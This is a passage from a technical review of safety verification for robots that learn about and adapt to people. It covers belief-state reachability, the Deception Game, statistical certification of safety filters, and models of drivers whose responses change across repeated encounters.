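Defenders can fairly answer that no single proof covers every harm, and that ruling out collisions lets engineers concentrate on the rest. Extending the proof to attention would be difficult. Engineers could add attention to the state x and the margin g, but they would need a limit on how quickly attention can fade, and they can't get one from human biomechanics.

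## Verifying a robot that learns about the person as it acts

A robot that plans for the worst possible person has to be cautious around everyone. It can be less cautious if it learns during the encounter what this person is likely to do and stops guarding against everything else. For example, an automated car waiting to turn left across oncoming traffic can go once it is confident that the oncoming driver is turning too. But if it becomes confident too soon, or in the wrong prediction, it stops guarding against what the driver is about to do. Engineers therefore have to verify the learning together with the motion.

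### The learning rule as part of the system

Many robots keep a belief state and update it with Bayes' rule after each observation. *Analyzing Human Models that Adapt Online* (Bajcsy, Siththaranjan and colleagues, 2021) treats this update as a dynamical system. The robot's current belief is the state, and the person's behaviour is the input that changes it, just as steering changes a car's position. Reachability analysis can then find which beliefs the robot could arrive at, and how soon.

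Let x be the person's physical state and p the probability that the robot gives to one of two goals, such as turning left. The joint state is z = (x, p), and each action v by the person changes both parts:

xₜ₊₁ = f(xₜ, vₜ)

pₜ₊₁ = L(pₜ, xₜ, vₜ)

Here L is the learning rule. In an invented example, the oncoming driver can take one of four actions at each step, and the robot's model gives each action a probability that depends on the driver's goal.

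| Driver's action | Probability if turning left | Probability if going straight |
|---|---|---|
| Slows sharply | 0.32 | 0.08 |
| Slows slightly | 0.33 | 0.27 |
| Holds speed | 0.27 | 0.33 |
| Speeds up | 0.08 | 0.32 |

Bayes' rule multiplies the odds of a left turn by the ratio of the two probabilities. Slowing sharply multiplies them by 0.32 / 0.08 = 4, so from even odds, p rises to 0.80 after one such observation and to 16/17, or about 0.94, after two. Slowing slightly favours a left turn by only 0.55 to 0.45, which multiplies the odds by 11/9. Ten of these observations bring the odds to about 7.4 and eleven bring them to 9.1. Since 90% confidence requires odds of 9 to 1, the robot needs 11 steps to reach it instead of 2.

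### Best-case and worst-case time to learn

With only four actions, it is easy to pick out the fastest and slowest sequences by hand. For a real robot, the physical state also limits what the person can do next, so a computer has to search. Let c(z) = 0.9 − p, which is zero or less once the robot is 90% confident of a left turn. The value function V gives the closest the system can come to that target before a final step T, and the computer works it out backwards:

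V_T(z) = c(z)

Vₜ(z) = min { c(z), minᵥ Vₜ₊₁(F(z, v)) }

F combines the two update rules above. The time to learn is the smallest number of remaining steps for which the value at the starting state is zero or less. The inner minimum is taken at the action that helps the robot most, so this is the best case, as if the driver were trying to make the goal obvious. Replacing minᵥ with maxᵥ gives the worst case, in which the driver hides the goal for as long as possible.

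The worst case depends on which actions the driver is allowed to take. If every action is allowed, a driver who is turning left could speed up at each step, and the robot would become ever more certain of the wrong goal. Bajcsy and colleagues therefore prefer to count only actions that are likely enough given the true goal. The designer picks the threshold. At 0.3 in the example, a driver turning left can only slow down, sharply or slightly, so the worst case is 11 steps. Lowering the threshold to 0.25 also lets the driver hold speed forever, so the robot might never learn the goal and there is no usable guarantee.

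The number of steps also depends on the robot's starting belief. If the robot initially gives a left turn a probability of only 10%, the best case rises from 2 steps to 4 and the worst case from 11 to 22.

Much of this method comes from earlier work by the same group. In *A Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability-Based Framework for Predicting and Analyzing Human Motion*, Bansal, Bajcsy and colleagues (2019) considered a robot that has to tell whether a pedestrian is walking straight ahead or moving at random. If the robot starts out 10% confident that the pedestrian is walking straight, it needs between 3.2 and 11.2 seconds to become 90% confident. It takes longest when the person keeps walking 15 degrees off the straight line, a direction just likely enough to pass the probability threshold. Many encounters, including most merges, are over in less than 11 seconds.

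### Committing to a plan too early

Bajcsy and colleagues used the worst-case time to decide how long a car should plan for more than one possible path of another driver. In their simulation, an automated car turns left at a junction without traffic lights while an oncoming driver either turns left or goes straight. The automated car uses contingency planning, so its plan avoids both possible paths until a branching time. After that, it follows a plan that avoids only the path it predicts the other driver will take.

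The researchers compared three planners. The first guarded against both paths throughout. The second branched after 0.33 seconds, which allowed fewer than four observations. The third branched after the longest it could take the robot to become 90% confident of either goal. The researchers varied the cars' starting speeds, the driver's true goal and the robot's initial belief. The table gives averages, and a negative gap means the cars overlapped.

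| Planner | Initial belief | Distance left to the car's goal (m) | Smallest gap between cars (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guards against both | Not used | 6.88 | 0.73 |
| Branches after 0.33 s | Correct | 5.13 | 0.19 |
| Branches after 0.33 s | Incorrect | 5.13 | −1.55 |
| Branches after 0.33 s | Even odds | 6.10 | −0.76 |
| Branches at worst-case time | Correct | 2.33 | 0.58 |
| Branches at worst-case time | Incorrect | 5.25 | 0.54 |
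| Branches at worst-case time | Even odds | 3.42 | 0.55 |

The planner that committed early caused collisions unless its initial belief was correct. Waiting until the worst-case time to commit kept the average gap above half a metre whatever the car believed at the start, and the car still travelled further than it did with the planner that never committed.

Some runs may have ended in a collision despite the average gaps. For the planner that waited, the standard deviation of the gap was between 0.77 and 0.88 metres, which is larger than the average gap. The standard deviation also exceeded the average for the planner that guarded against both paths. Bajcsy and colleagues chose the early branching time to show what an uninformed choice can do, so a designer without their analysis could do better than the comparison suggests.

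### Noticing that the model is wrong

The analysis so far assumes that one of the robot's hypotheses about the person is true. A regular user whose habits have changed may fit none of them. Some robots therefore estimate how well their model fits the person, and keep further away when the fit is poor.

Bajcsy and colleagues computed the least time a robot needs to become 90% confident that its model of a person has failed. The simulated robot expected a person in a bookshop to walk toward the door. The minimum time it needed to notice that the person was doing something else ranged from 0.9 to 2.72 seconds, depending on where the person started. Noticing took longer in a cramped corner, where every available move might still lead to the door, than in open space, where the person could give clear evidence by walking straight away from it. The robot also took longer if it began with high confidence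 in its model.

These are best cases, so no real person could reveal the change faster. At the simulated walking speed of 0.6 metres per second, a person covers about 1.6 metres in 2.72 seconds, and the robot may be planning around an outdated habit that whole time. Bajcsy and colleagues conclude that robots should be more cautious in confined spaces, where learning is slower.

Designers can also choose a starting estimate that is easy to correct. In another simulation, the robot had to learn how strongly a person avoids obstacles. When it first assumed strong avoidance, it needed about 4.7 seconds to learn that the person was mainly heading for a goal. From a different starting estimate, it could learn any other value in under 2.2 seconds.

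Bansal and colleagues reduce the dependence on the model in another way. Their predictor uses probabilities only to sort actions into likely and unlikely, and treats all the likely ones as equally possible. In one test, the robot assumed that a person was heading for one of two goals, but the person walked straight between them. The robot gave the middle path too little probability and collided with the person when it used ordinary Bayesian prediction, but passed safely when it used the new predictor.

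### A game against someone who may mislead

In the time-to-learn analysis the robot only watches, but a real robot's movements affect what people do and therefore what it can learn about them. *Deception Game* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) includes the robot's actions by extending the safety game to the joint state, so the moves of the robot and its imagined opponent can affect both physical positions and the robot's belief.

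The main example is a car approaching a person who is crossing the road, either on foot or on a Segway, a two-wheeled electric vehicle. In the model, a pedestrian can cross in either direction at up to 2 metres per second, while a rider can move in only one direction, at up to 8 metres per second. A car that guards against both must allow for 8 metres of movement in the next second, but only 2 metres if it can rule out the rider.

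The robot rules out a type of person only for as long as its probability is below a threshold, such as 20%. The actions of all the types that remain form the inferred control bound, Û(z). As soon as a type's probability climbs back to the threshold, its actions return to the bound. The value function for safety is then

V(z) = min { g(x), maxᵤ min_{v ∈ Û(z)} V(F(z, u, v)) }

where x now covers both the car and the person. This is the Isaacs equation for physical states with two changes: the state includes the belief, and the person can choose only actions in Û(z). Hu and colleagues' full version also requires the car to reach a target and allows for sensor noise. If the threshold is zero, no type ever drops out and the game becomes the ordinary worst case.

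The opponent can mislead the robot by behaving ambiguously, which keeps both types possible and lets the opponent exploit the uncertainty later. The robot can respond with an action that forces the opponent to reveal its type. In one simulation, the opponent alternated between moves typical of a pedestrian and of a rider. The car then turned left, and the opponent tried to block it by moving in a direction that no rider could take. This revealed that the opponent was a pedestrian, and the car turned right and passed in front.

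The robot can always stay safe if the exact value of the starting state is zero or more and every action the person takes lies in Û(z). Hu and colleagues call the second condition the inference hypothesis. It means that before the person takes an action, the robot must already assign enough probability to at least one type that could take it.

They ran 1,000 simulated trials for each combination of policy and opponent. One policy assumed the opponent was the most likely type. Another permanently discarded unlikely types, and a third guarded against every type throughout. The smaller version of the problem has five numbers in its joint state, few enough to solve almost exactly on a grid. The larger has 18 and needs neural networks. The table gives the share of trials that failed because the car collided or left the road.

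| Version and opponent | Trusts best guess | Discards unlikely types | Guards against all types | Deception Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small, plausible actions only | 11% | 3.1% | 0% | 0% |
| Small, less plausible actions allowed | 16.4% | 3.7% | 0% | 3.3% |
| Large, hostile but plausible | 40.7% | 31.2% | 22.3% | 5.7% |
| Large, hostile and unrestricted | 62.5% | 51.3% | 8.1% | 36.4% |
| Large, ordinary person with some randomness | 10.3% | 6% | 5.2% | 0.5% |

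In the small version, the Deception Game policy never failed while the inference hypothesis held, as the theory predicts. It finished in 4.73 seconds on average, compared with 6.27 for the cautious policy, which guarded against all types. In the large version, the cautious policy failed or ran out of time in 84.6% of trials against the hostile but plausible opponent, compared with 5.9% for the Deception Game policy. Even a plausible opponent caused some failures because the theorem does not cover the neural approximation.

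For repeated encounters, the most worrying result is that the policy, which did very well against an ordinary person, failed 36.4% of the time against an unrestricted opponent. Few commuters are hostile, but one whose habits have changed since last month may do something the car has ruled out, leaving it with less room than it needs. Guarding against all types was much safer when the opponent was unrestricted, although the car rarely completed the trip.

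The policy can tolerate some unexpected behaviour, although a single simulated run only illustrates this. In that run, the car began 92% confident that the person would not cross, and the person later violated the inference hypothesis as well. The car still updated its belief in time to avoid a collision, while the two less cautious policies led to collisions with the person.

Hu and colleagues also applied the method to a neural network that predicts traffic, but only at one junction from Waymo's public driving data. The network predicts 64 possible futures at each step, so the joint state has 200 numbers. The simulated opponent found small deviations that could sharply change the network's predictions. A car that just replans whenever its predictions change is therefore vulnerable to anyone who can manipulate them.

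### Certifying a filter with imperfect inference

The 2023 guarantee holds only if the value function is exact and the person never does anything the robot has ruled out. Neither condition is realistic for a problem described by 18 numbers. *Permissive Safety Through Trusted Inference* replaces both conditions with a statistical test of the finished filter.

The engineer draws N random starting states from the set that the filter treats as safe and simulates an encounter from each. In k of these runs, something goes wrong. The engineer then chooses a failure rate ε and a small number β that satisfy

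Σᵢ₌₀ᵏ C(N, i) εⁱ (1 − ε)ᴺ⁻ⁱ ≤ β

The left side is the probability of seeing k failures or fewer if the true failure rate were ε. If that probability is tiny, the true rate is almost certainly lower. The engineer can then state, with confidence 1 − β, that the failure rate is at most ε.

The test used the crossing example, with seven numbers describing the physical state and eleven describing the belief. The filter failed in 438 of 20,000 ten-second runs against an opponent trained to cause failures. This gives 99.999% confidence that at least 97.34% of encounters are safe.

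Most of the failures occurred because the person did something outside the inferred bound. This happened in 475 runs, of which 338 (71%) failed. Of the other 19,525 runs, only 100 (about 0.5%) failed. The usual remedy for a low score is to demand a larger safety margin everywhere, but this restricts the car even where its inference is reliable.

The new method instead trains a classifier to predict from the starting state whether inference will be reliable. It certifies the filter only in the trusted inference region, the part of the safe set where the classifier predicts reliable inference. In 20,000 new runs from that region, the filter failed 107 times, and the certified share of safe encounters rose to 99.21%. Inference had failed in 101 of those 107 runs, so the classifier had missed some of the dangerous starting states.

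In use, the car checks at the start of an encounter whether it is in the trusted region. If not, it hands control to a human driver or switches to a more cautious filter. On test data, the classifier rejected 4.67% of starts and misjudged 0.92%. Training the classifier took a million simulated starts in addition to the 20,000 runs.

The certificate applies to one fixed opponent, and it assumes that using the filter does not change how people behave. The paper argues that a less aggressive person should cause no more failures than the trained opponent. This is reasonable for most people, but it is not part of the proof. A person who has learned the filter's weaknesses could be harder to deal with than an opponent trained before the car went into use.

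### How many runs are enough?

If no run fails, the binomial condition reduces to (1 − ε)ᴺ ≤ β, which gives the required number of runs directly:

N ≥ ln β / ln(1 − ε)

A failure rate below 1% at 99.9% confidence corresponds to ε = 0.01 and β = 0.001. Then N must be at least 6.908 / 0.01005 ≈ 687.3, so the engineer needs 688 runs without a failure. If one run fails, the number rises to 920.

The number of runs needed does not depend on how many dimensions the problem has, so the test works for robots far too complex to check on a grid. The number rises steeply as the acceptable failure rate falls, and for a rate below one in a million, the engineer needs about 6.9 million runs without a failure.

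The certificate above allows a failure rate of up to 0.79% per encounter. At that rate, a regular user would have about a 55% chance of at least one failure in 100 independent encounters. An ordinary person would cause far fewer failures than the trained opponent, but the certificate does not measure how many fewer.

### Exploring safely to improve the model

Since so many failures follow from wrong inferences, a better model of the person should make the robot both safer and less cautious. A robot can improve its model by choosing movements that reveal how people respond. In *Safe and Efficient Exploration of Human Models During Human-Robot Interaction*, Pandya and Liu (2022) tested whether a robot can do this while a safety controller keeps it at a distance from the person.

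In the simulation, a person walks toward a goal and veers away from the robot, more strongly when the robot is closer. One version of the robot sought out situations where it was uncertain about the person, another avoided them, and a third simply headed for its own goal. The table gives the average number of times the safety controller stepped in during 100 time steps.

| What the robot had to learn | Seeks uncertainty | Avoids uncertainty | Heads for its goal |
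|---|---|---|---|
| How the person moves when alone | 4.6 | 4.6 | 5.2 |
| How the person reacts to the robot | 19.7 | 0.9 | 6.3 |
| Both | 13.2 | 4.5 | 7.0 |

Exploration made no difference when the robot only had to learn how the person moves when alone, because it could learn that from anywhere. When it had to learn how the person reacts, the robot that sought uncertainty ended up with the model that best predicted new situations. The robot that avoided uncertainty soon made accurate predictions during the encounter but did worst in new situations, because it had moved away from the person and never learned how they react at close range. A robot can therefore have a low prediction error during use just because it has kept its distance.

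The safety controller made exploration less effective because it kept the robot out of the positions where it would have learned most. This effect almost disappeared when the simulated person also reacted to the robot from further away. In that case, the two robots that accounted for uncertainty could safely reach more positions at the next step than the one that ignored it.

The results are averages over ten starting positions, all with a simulated person. That person followed a fixed formula, whereas a real worker would be learning too. If a robot repeatedly moves close to people to see how they react, they may come to expect it, which would change the behaviour the robot is trying to measure.

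### What repeated encounters would require

Most of these methods update the robot's belief as if the hidden facts about the person did not change. This is usually reasonable within one encounter, since a pedestrian is unlikely to switch to a Segway while crossing the road. *Safe Meta-Reinforcement Learning via Information Space Reachability* (Li, Tang and Azizan, 2026), the newest work, makes a similar assumption. It computes the probability that a robot stays safe forever while it works out which of many tasks it faces, but the task stays the same throughout. Two of the earlier studies allow for some change. Bansal and colleagues included a term in their equations for changes in the person's behaviour, but set it to zero in their worked example. Pandya and Liu let the robot's model of the person vary over time, but tested it only within single interactions of 100 time steps.

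Assuming that the person stays the same between encounters can do harm. Suppose a car carries its belief about a driver from one morning to the next, and the evidence from each of 20 merges in a row favours "makes room" over "does not" by 0.8 to 0.2. If the car started from even odds, its probability that the driver will not make room falls below one in a trillion. If the driver then stops making room, it takes 18 equally clear observations to bring that probability back above 5%. Until then, a safety filter that ignores possibilities below 5% does not account for the driver's new behaviour. Starting from even odds every morning would avoid the problem, but the car would discard what it had learned about the driver.

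A full analysis would need a second value function, over whatever carries over from one encounter to the next. Let s = (h, r, p) be the person's strategy, the robot's parameters and the robot's belief at the start of an encounter. Let M(s) be the smallest safety margin during an encounter that starts this way. One way to write the condition for all future encounters is

W(s) = min { M(s), min W(s′) }

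where s′ ranges over every starting condition that could follow from s. The pair stays safe if W(s) is zero or more. Since the robot cannot observe h, this would have to hold for every h that might be true.

The existing methods can estimate M for a person who stays the same. To compute W, engineers would also need a limit on how much h can change from one encounter to the next. Without one, s′ includes every possible person and the analysis becomes an ordinary worst-case analysis. The studies of drivers are too small to provide this limit. The robot's belief update would also have to allow for changes in h, so that a long history does not make the robot overconfident.

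The analysis would then have to cover changes in r, and some progress has been made on this. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues carry a guarantee from one version of the robot's behaviour to the next. Binny and Dixit (2025), in *Who Moved My Distribution?*, study a robot that adjusts its safety distances while the agents around it respond to each adjustment. They prove that this process settles if the sensitivity of the safety distances to the other agents' behaviour, multiplied by the sensitivity of that behaviour to the safety distances, is below 1. In their simulations, the robot's success rate was up to 9.6% higher than with other conformal methods.

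Their guarantee applies to the point where the process settles. *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) distinguishes such results from guarantees that hold after every update, which matter more to people who meet the robot before it settles. In both methods, r changes but h stays fixed.

Finally, a statistical certificate would have to cover the whole series of encounters. Keeping the risk of each encounter below one in a million is enough to keep the total risk over 10,000 encounters below 1%, and demonstrating this takes the 6.9 million failure-free runs calculated above. Those runs would also have to include people at every stage of their history with the robot, because newcomers cannot represent experienced users.

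## Models of a person whose responses change

The missing limit on how much h can change between encounters has to come from a model of how people change, and even a crude model helps. In the earlier example, after 20 cooperative merges in a row, the car needed 18 clear observations to raise its probability for the driver's new habit back above 5%. Suppose the car instead assumes, before each merge, a 1% chance that the driver has switched from one habit to the other. After the same 20 merges, it still gives the new habit a probability of about 0.3%, and one clear observation raises that above 5%.

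The designer has to choose the switching chance carefully. At 10%, the probability that the driver is uncooperative would never fall below about 13% before a merge, so a filter with a 5% threshold would guard against an uncooperative driver at every merge.

### Three models of one driver

The simplest model assumes that the driver always gives the best reply to the car's planned actions. The car used this model in Sagheb and colleagues' 36-encounter experiment. The modelled driver gains points for speed and loses 100 for each time step in a collision. If holding speed would gain 20 points but cause a collision, the best reply is to make room. The modelled driver does so however many times it has met the car, whereas the real drivers in the experiment gradually stopped yielding.

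A second kind of model gives the driver a hidden strategy, z, that changes between encounters by a fixed rule:

zₖ₊₁ = f(zₖ, τₖ)

As before, τₖ is the record of encounter k. The rule might be that the driver is defensive the morning after the car pushes in and assertive the morning after it waits. The driver's behaviour changes, but always in the same way after the same events.

In the third kind of model, the rule itself can change. Sagheb and colleagues built a simulated driver who normally responds to the car's moves. If the car has merged in front in more than three of the last six encounters, the driver starts moving first and expects the car to react. After a crash, the driver goes back to responding.

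Suppose that the driver starts out defensive and the car pushes in every morning.

| Model of the driver | Mornings 1–4 | Morning 5 | What stays fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best reply | Makes room | Makes room | The response to each plan |
| Hidden strategy with a fixed rule | Makes room | Makes room | The rule that changes the strategy |
| Rule that can change | Makes room | Closes the gap | How the rule changes |

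A four-day trial could not distinguish between these models. An engineer who chose either of the first two would expect there to be room for the car on the fifth morning.

### Fast and slow change

Sagheb and colleagues describe the third kind of model with a fast hidden state, z, and slowly changing parameters, φ. With x for the physical state, u for the robot's action and v for the person's, their equations are

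vₜ = ρ(xₜ, zₜ)

zₜ₊₁ = gₛ(xₜ, uₜ, vₜ, zₜ, φₜ)

φₜ₊₁ = gₗ(xₜ, uₜ, vₜ, φₜ)

Here z could be whether the driver is currently defensive or aggressive, and φ could be the rule "slow down if the car merges, otherwise accelerate". The function gₛ applies that rule, and gₗ changes it. Together, z and φ replace the single strategy h. The step t can be a moment within an encounter or a whole encounter.

The robot then faces a mixed-observability Markov decision process, in which the next state depends only on the current state and action, and the robot can measure x but not z or φ. It keeps a belief over the hidden values and updates it after each of the person's actions. It then uses gₛ and gₗ to project the belief forward, and picks the action with the highest expected total reward over all the encounters it plans for.

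A model of how the driver's responses change lets the robot weigh today's merge against later ones. Pushing in may save time today but make the driver more likely to adopt a less cooperative rule. The robot may also choose an action because the driver's response will reveal which rule the driver is following.

The two simpler models are special cases. If φ never changes and the robot expects to learn all the hidden values at the next step, the model becomes the second kind, and the robot has no reason to gather information. If there is no φ and the driver can see the robot's plan in advance, the model becomes the best-reply model.

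Exact solutions are practical only for small problems, and every extra person adds another z and φ. Sagheb and colleagues therefore used approximate solvers, which provide no safety guarantee.

### Tests with simulated and real people

Over 100 encounters with the simulated driver who switches roles, a car using the framework slowed the driver down more and collided less often than a car using the best-reply model. But the framework's φ had only two possible values, one for each role the simulated driver could take. Nobody can list in advance all the rules that real drivers might follow.

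In the first study with real people, 11 participants walked back and forth across a room to collect blocks while a drone crossed their path. Each person met two versions of the drone 25 times each. One used the best-reply model and always yielded at the same distance. The other used a simplified version of the framework in which φ was the person's estimate of the drone's goals. This drone received a bonus for keeping that estimate uncertain:

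total reward = task reward + λ × (uncertainty in φₜ₊₁)

The designer sets the weight λ. In practice, the drone switched at random between yielding early and yielding late. It spent less time backing away from people than the best-reply drone did (p < .001), so people gave way to it more.

The study provides less evidence about long-run change than about the average over 25 crossings. People made the best-reply drone back off more in the last eight crossings than in the first eight, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = .09). The test for the main result also treated repeated crossings by the same 11 people as independent, which overstates the certainty of that result.

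In the second study, 20 people drove a simulated car beside an automated one on a highway and at an intersection. They had 30 encounters in each setting with each of three controllers. One controller used a near-exact solution of the framework, and another used the best-reply model. The third added random noise to the best-reply controller's actions, to test whether being less predictable was enough to keep people yielding.

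The framework's car held people back more than either of the other two cars in both settings (p < .001). At the intersection, it also had fewer collisions than both. On the highway, it collided about as often as the noisy car. People found the framework's car the hardest of the three to predict and felt they changed their own driving more because of it.

Both studies measured how well the robot achieved its aims. A verifier would also need to know how accurately the robot predicted changes in a person's rule, which neither study tested.

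### People the robot has not met

An earlier algorithm, Robustly Influencing Latent Intent, which Parekh, Habibian and Losey introduced in *RILI* (2022), has some features of the third kind of model. The robot estimates both the person's strategy and the rule that changes that strategy. The rule switches at random, because a new person arrives or the same person changes. Sagheb and colleagues later added the possibility that the robot's own behaviour causes the switch.

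In the original user study, the robot practised with four simulated response rules. It then learned within 35 encounters to pass blocks in ways that led people to build the right tower. But the researchers had assigned each participant one of three rules, so the study could not show how people's responses change when no rule is assigned.

Parekh and Losey (2022), in *Learning Latent Representations to Co-Adapt to Humans*, gave people more freedom. In a virtual game of tag, 22 people played a total of 15,000 rounds against each of two algorithms, RILI and one that assumed everyone follows the same rule. Both started with no experience, and RILI caught people 37% more often. In another study, a robot arm that had practised with three simulated types of partner tried to match the blocks that people chose. RILI did better with 10 of the 11 participants. The exception was a person who happened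 to use an unfamiliar pattern with RILI and a familiar one with the other algorithm.

The researchers also turned suggestions from an online survey into four new rules for a simulated player. RILI's performance dropped under these rules and recovered over 1,000 encounters. A commuter who merged once per working day would take about four years to reach that number. Parekh and Losey acknowledge that the robot may react more slowly to people who differ from its simulated partners, and that learning from scratch takes many encounters.

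They also derive a bound on performance with new people, for a robot that has stopped learning. Let the cost of an encounter lie between 0 and 1, for example 1 for a collision and 0 otherwise. If the robot has trained with N different response rules, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

average cost with new people ≤ average cost so far + √[(K + ln(2√N / δ)) / 2N]

K measures how far the robot's learned estimates have moved from their starting point. Even if K were zero, the square root would be about 0.26 with 40 rules and 95% confidence. The bound therefore allows a collision rate of up to about 26% with new people, even for a robot with no collisions so far. Reducing the square root to 0.01 would take about 45,000 rules.

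The bound also requires the new people to come from the same population as the earlier ones, which may not be true of experienced users.

### Predicting people and steering them

Engineers can use a model of how a person's responses change to predict whether the person and robot will stay safe, or a robot can use it to influence the person. To influence the person, the robot mostly needs the model to be right on average, because it maximises expected reward. A verifier, however, would look for the smallest safety margin possible under any z and φ consistent with the evidence. For example, a 1% chance that a driver will close the gap barely changes the expected reward, but it may determine whether a merge is safe enough.

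Sagheb and colleagues study steering, which they call influence. They define a robot as influencing a person if the robot changes how the person acts and the robot's expected reward rises.

The case for steering is that robots change people's behaviour whether or not anyone plans it, and a robot that can foresee a harmful change can avoid causing it. A car whose objective is a safe traffic speed could also slow down a speeding driver. Steering might make verification easier too, if it keeps a driver's habits the same. Parekh and Losey compare RILI with an algorithm called SILI, which encourages the robot to keep the other player's strategy constant.

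The objection is that steering serves the robot's objective, and nothing in the definition requires the person to benefit. In the driving studies, the car's aim conflicted with the people's, and safety was just one term in its reward:

reward = −(person's speed) − 10 if there is a collision

The car's objective penalised a time step in collision only as much as 10 units of the person's speed, so optimising it could allow some collisions in exchange for slower drivers. A separate safety filter could rule out that trade-off, but it would not stop the car from holding people up to improve its score.

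Designers could put the person's interests into the reward, because the framework works with any reward function. They would then have to find out what the person's interests are and decide what the car should do when those interests conflict with its task.

### Learning the model from data

Both uses need a realistic gₗ, which is hard to learn because people may rarely change their rules. A commuter who changes rules twice a year provides only two examples in that time. Engineers could combine data from many commuters, but they would have to assume that the commuters change their rules in similar ways.

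Change is easier to study in a laboratory task where both sides adapt quickly. University of Washington researchers published such a study in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2026, and *UW research team applies game theory to create a new framework* (Gillam, 2026) describes the set-up. Participants wore electrodes on a forearm and contracted their muscles to make a cursor follow a target on a screen. A decoder, the algorithm that turns muscle signals into cursor velocity, adapted to them while they learned to use it.

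*Predicting and Shaping Human-Machine Interactions in Closed-loop, Co-adaptive Neural Interfaces*, an earlier version of the study by Madduri, Yamagami and colleagues, reports tests with 14 people. The researchers modelled the person and the decoder as two players in a game. According to Orange's *co adaptation when the algorithm learns too fast for humans*, the person tries to reach the target with little effort, and the decoder's objective is to reduce errors without adjusting itself too much.

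*Modeling and Shaping Human-Machine Interactions in Closed-loop, Co-adaptive Neural Interfaces* (Madduri, 2024), the thesis behind the study, reports that the decoder's learning rate affected performance and could disrupt the joint adaptation. A penalty on the decoder's "effort" changed how much effort people made but not how well they performed. In a simplified case where cursor speed is the muscle signal multiplied by the decoder's gain, a signal of 2 with a gain of 0.5 gives the same speed as a signal of 1 with a gain of 1. An observer who looked only at the cursor would miss that the first person was working twice as hard.

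Madduri and colleagues conclude that their framework predicted the outcome of the joint adaptation and showed how the interface can shape users' behaviour. This is useful evidence because the user and the machine were both learning, and the researchers could vary how the machine learned. However, the task had no physical hazard, so it did not test a safety prediction.

### A changing user who looks fixed

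The second conclusion depends on measuring how the user changed. For each window of time, the researchers recorded the muscle signals v and the task variables x, such as the positions of the cursor and target. They then estimated the matrix E that best fitted v = Ex:

Ê = the E that minimises Σ ‖vₛ − Exₛ‖²

Changes in the estimate Ê from one window to the next have been treated as evidence that the user is adapting. Waggoner (2026) proves in *On the Identifiability of User Adaptation in Co-Adaptive Neural Interfaces* that these estimates do not, in general, determine the rule by which the user adapts.

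The proof compares two users. The first always follows v = E\*x, where E\* never changes. The second follows v = (E\* + Δₜ)x, where Δₜ varies over time. Waggoner chooses the variations so that they cancel out within each window:

Σ vₛxₛᵀ = E\* Σ xₛxₛᵀ

The best fit depends on the data only through these two sums, so E\* fits both users best.

The same thing can happen with a driver who brakes in proportion to how far the car cuts in. Let that distance be 1 on the first morning and 2 on the second. A driver with a fixed factor of 2 brakes by 2 and then 4. A driver whose factor falls from 2.8 to 1.8 brakes by 2.8 and then 3.6. The estimated factor is Σvx / Σx², which gives

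fixed driver: (2 × 1 + 4 × 2) / (1 + 4) = 2

changing driver: (2.8 × 1 + 3.6 × 2) / (1 + 4) = 2

The second driver has become less responsive, which the individual measurements show but the estimate doesn't. A factor of 2 fits the first driver's measurements exactly and the second driver's only roughly. Noise in real data could make that difference hard to see.

Even perfect measurements cannot separate the effects of two features of the car's behaviour that always change together. Suppose the car moves across faster whenever it cuts in closer, so that its closeness a always equals its speed b when both are suitably scaled.

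| Merge | a | b | Braking if the driver responds to closeness (2a) | Braking if to speed (2b) | Braking if to both (a + b) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gentle | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Hard | 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Close but slow | 2 | 1 | 4 | 2 | 3 |

If the car makes only gentle and hard merges, a driver who responds to closeness in January and to speed in June brakes exactly like a driver whose responses never change.

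The opposite mistake is also possible. If a driver's braking always equals the square of how far the car cuts in, the estimated factor is 1 when the car cuts in by 1 and 2 when it cuts in by 2. If the car became more assertive, the driver would seem to have changed, even though they were still following the same rule.

### Random probes

Waggoner attributes the problem to the design of the experiment and not to the game-theoretic framework. The main remedy is to add small random changes, δ, to the decoder, D:

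D̃ₜ = Dₜ + δₜ

Because these changes don't depend on the user's actions, they can help separate a change in the user's response from a change in the situations the user faces. In the driving example, the close but slow merge is such a probe, and one merge is enough to distinguish the three drivers. Waggoner also suggests limiting the forms the user's rule may take and running longer experiments that reset the decoder less often. The paper does not test these remedies.

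Probing is harder on a road, because the vehicle would have to vary its merges at random around people who have not agreed to take part. Each probe would have to pass the safety filter, and Pandya and Liu found that a safety controller kept their robot away from the positions where it would have learned most. Drivers might also respond to the randomness itself, as people did when the drone yielded at unpredictable distances.

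### Verifying the pair without knowing the person's rule

Waggoner concludes that claims based on such estimates should be about the person and machine together, not the person alone. Many safety properties already concern the pair, so this limits verification less than it may seem. For example, the gap between two cars depends on both drivers' actions, and engineers can measure it directly. The three drivers in the table brake identically as long as the car makes only gentle and hard merges. If the gap stays large enough with one of them, it also does with the others under the same conditions, so the engineer does not need to know which of them is driving the other car.

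That is no longer true when the car changes. If a software update makes it cut in close but slowly, the three drivers brake by 4, 2 and 3, and the engineer cannot tell from the old data which to expect. The engineer then needs either the driver's rule or new data from the updated car. A car that learns from its encounters can cause the same problem without a software update, so evidence about the pair applies only while the car makes the kinds of merge already in the data.

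## Predicting where mutual adaptation settles

When old data cannot show how people will respond to a changed robot, one can use game theory to calculate in advance where the people and the robot will settle, then check whether that outcome is safe. The calculation requires specifying each side's goals and how far each anticipates the other.

### Four kinds of equilibrium

In a Nash equilibrium, each side's action is the best reply to the other's current action. The commuter leaves the gap that suits them given how the car merges now, and the car merges in the way that works best given that gap. Neither choice accounts for how the other side would react to a change.

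In a Stackelberg equilibrium, the leader anticipates the follower's reply and chooses the action that gives the best outcome after it. If the human leads, the commuter picks a gap knowing how the car will respond.

In a consistent conjectural variations equilibrium, the human and the robot each have a conjecture about how the other would respond to a small change. Each acts as well as possible given that conjecture, and both conjectures are correct.

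In a reverse Stackelberg equilibrium, the leader commits to a rule for responding to the follower's action, rather than to a single action. For example, a car might merge gently whenever a driver makes room early and abruptly otherwise. The driver does whatever is best under that rule, and the leader chooses the rule with that response in mind.

### A game small enough to solve by hand

Chasnov, Ratliff and Burden (2023), in *Human adaptation to adaptive machines converges to game-theoretic equilibria*, compared these predictions with what people actually did. Each participant moved a cursor to choose a number h between −1 and 1, while an algorithm chose a number m. (Here h is a single action, not the person's whole strategy.) The height of a bar on the screen showed the person's cost, and the researchers asked participants to keep the bar as small as possible. Participants could not see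 m. The costs of the human and the machine were

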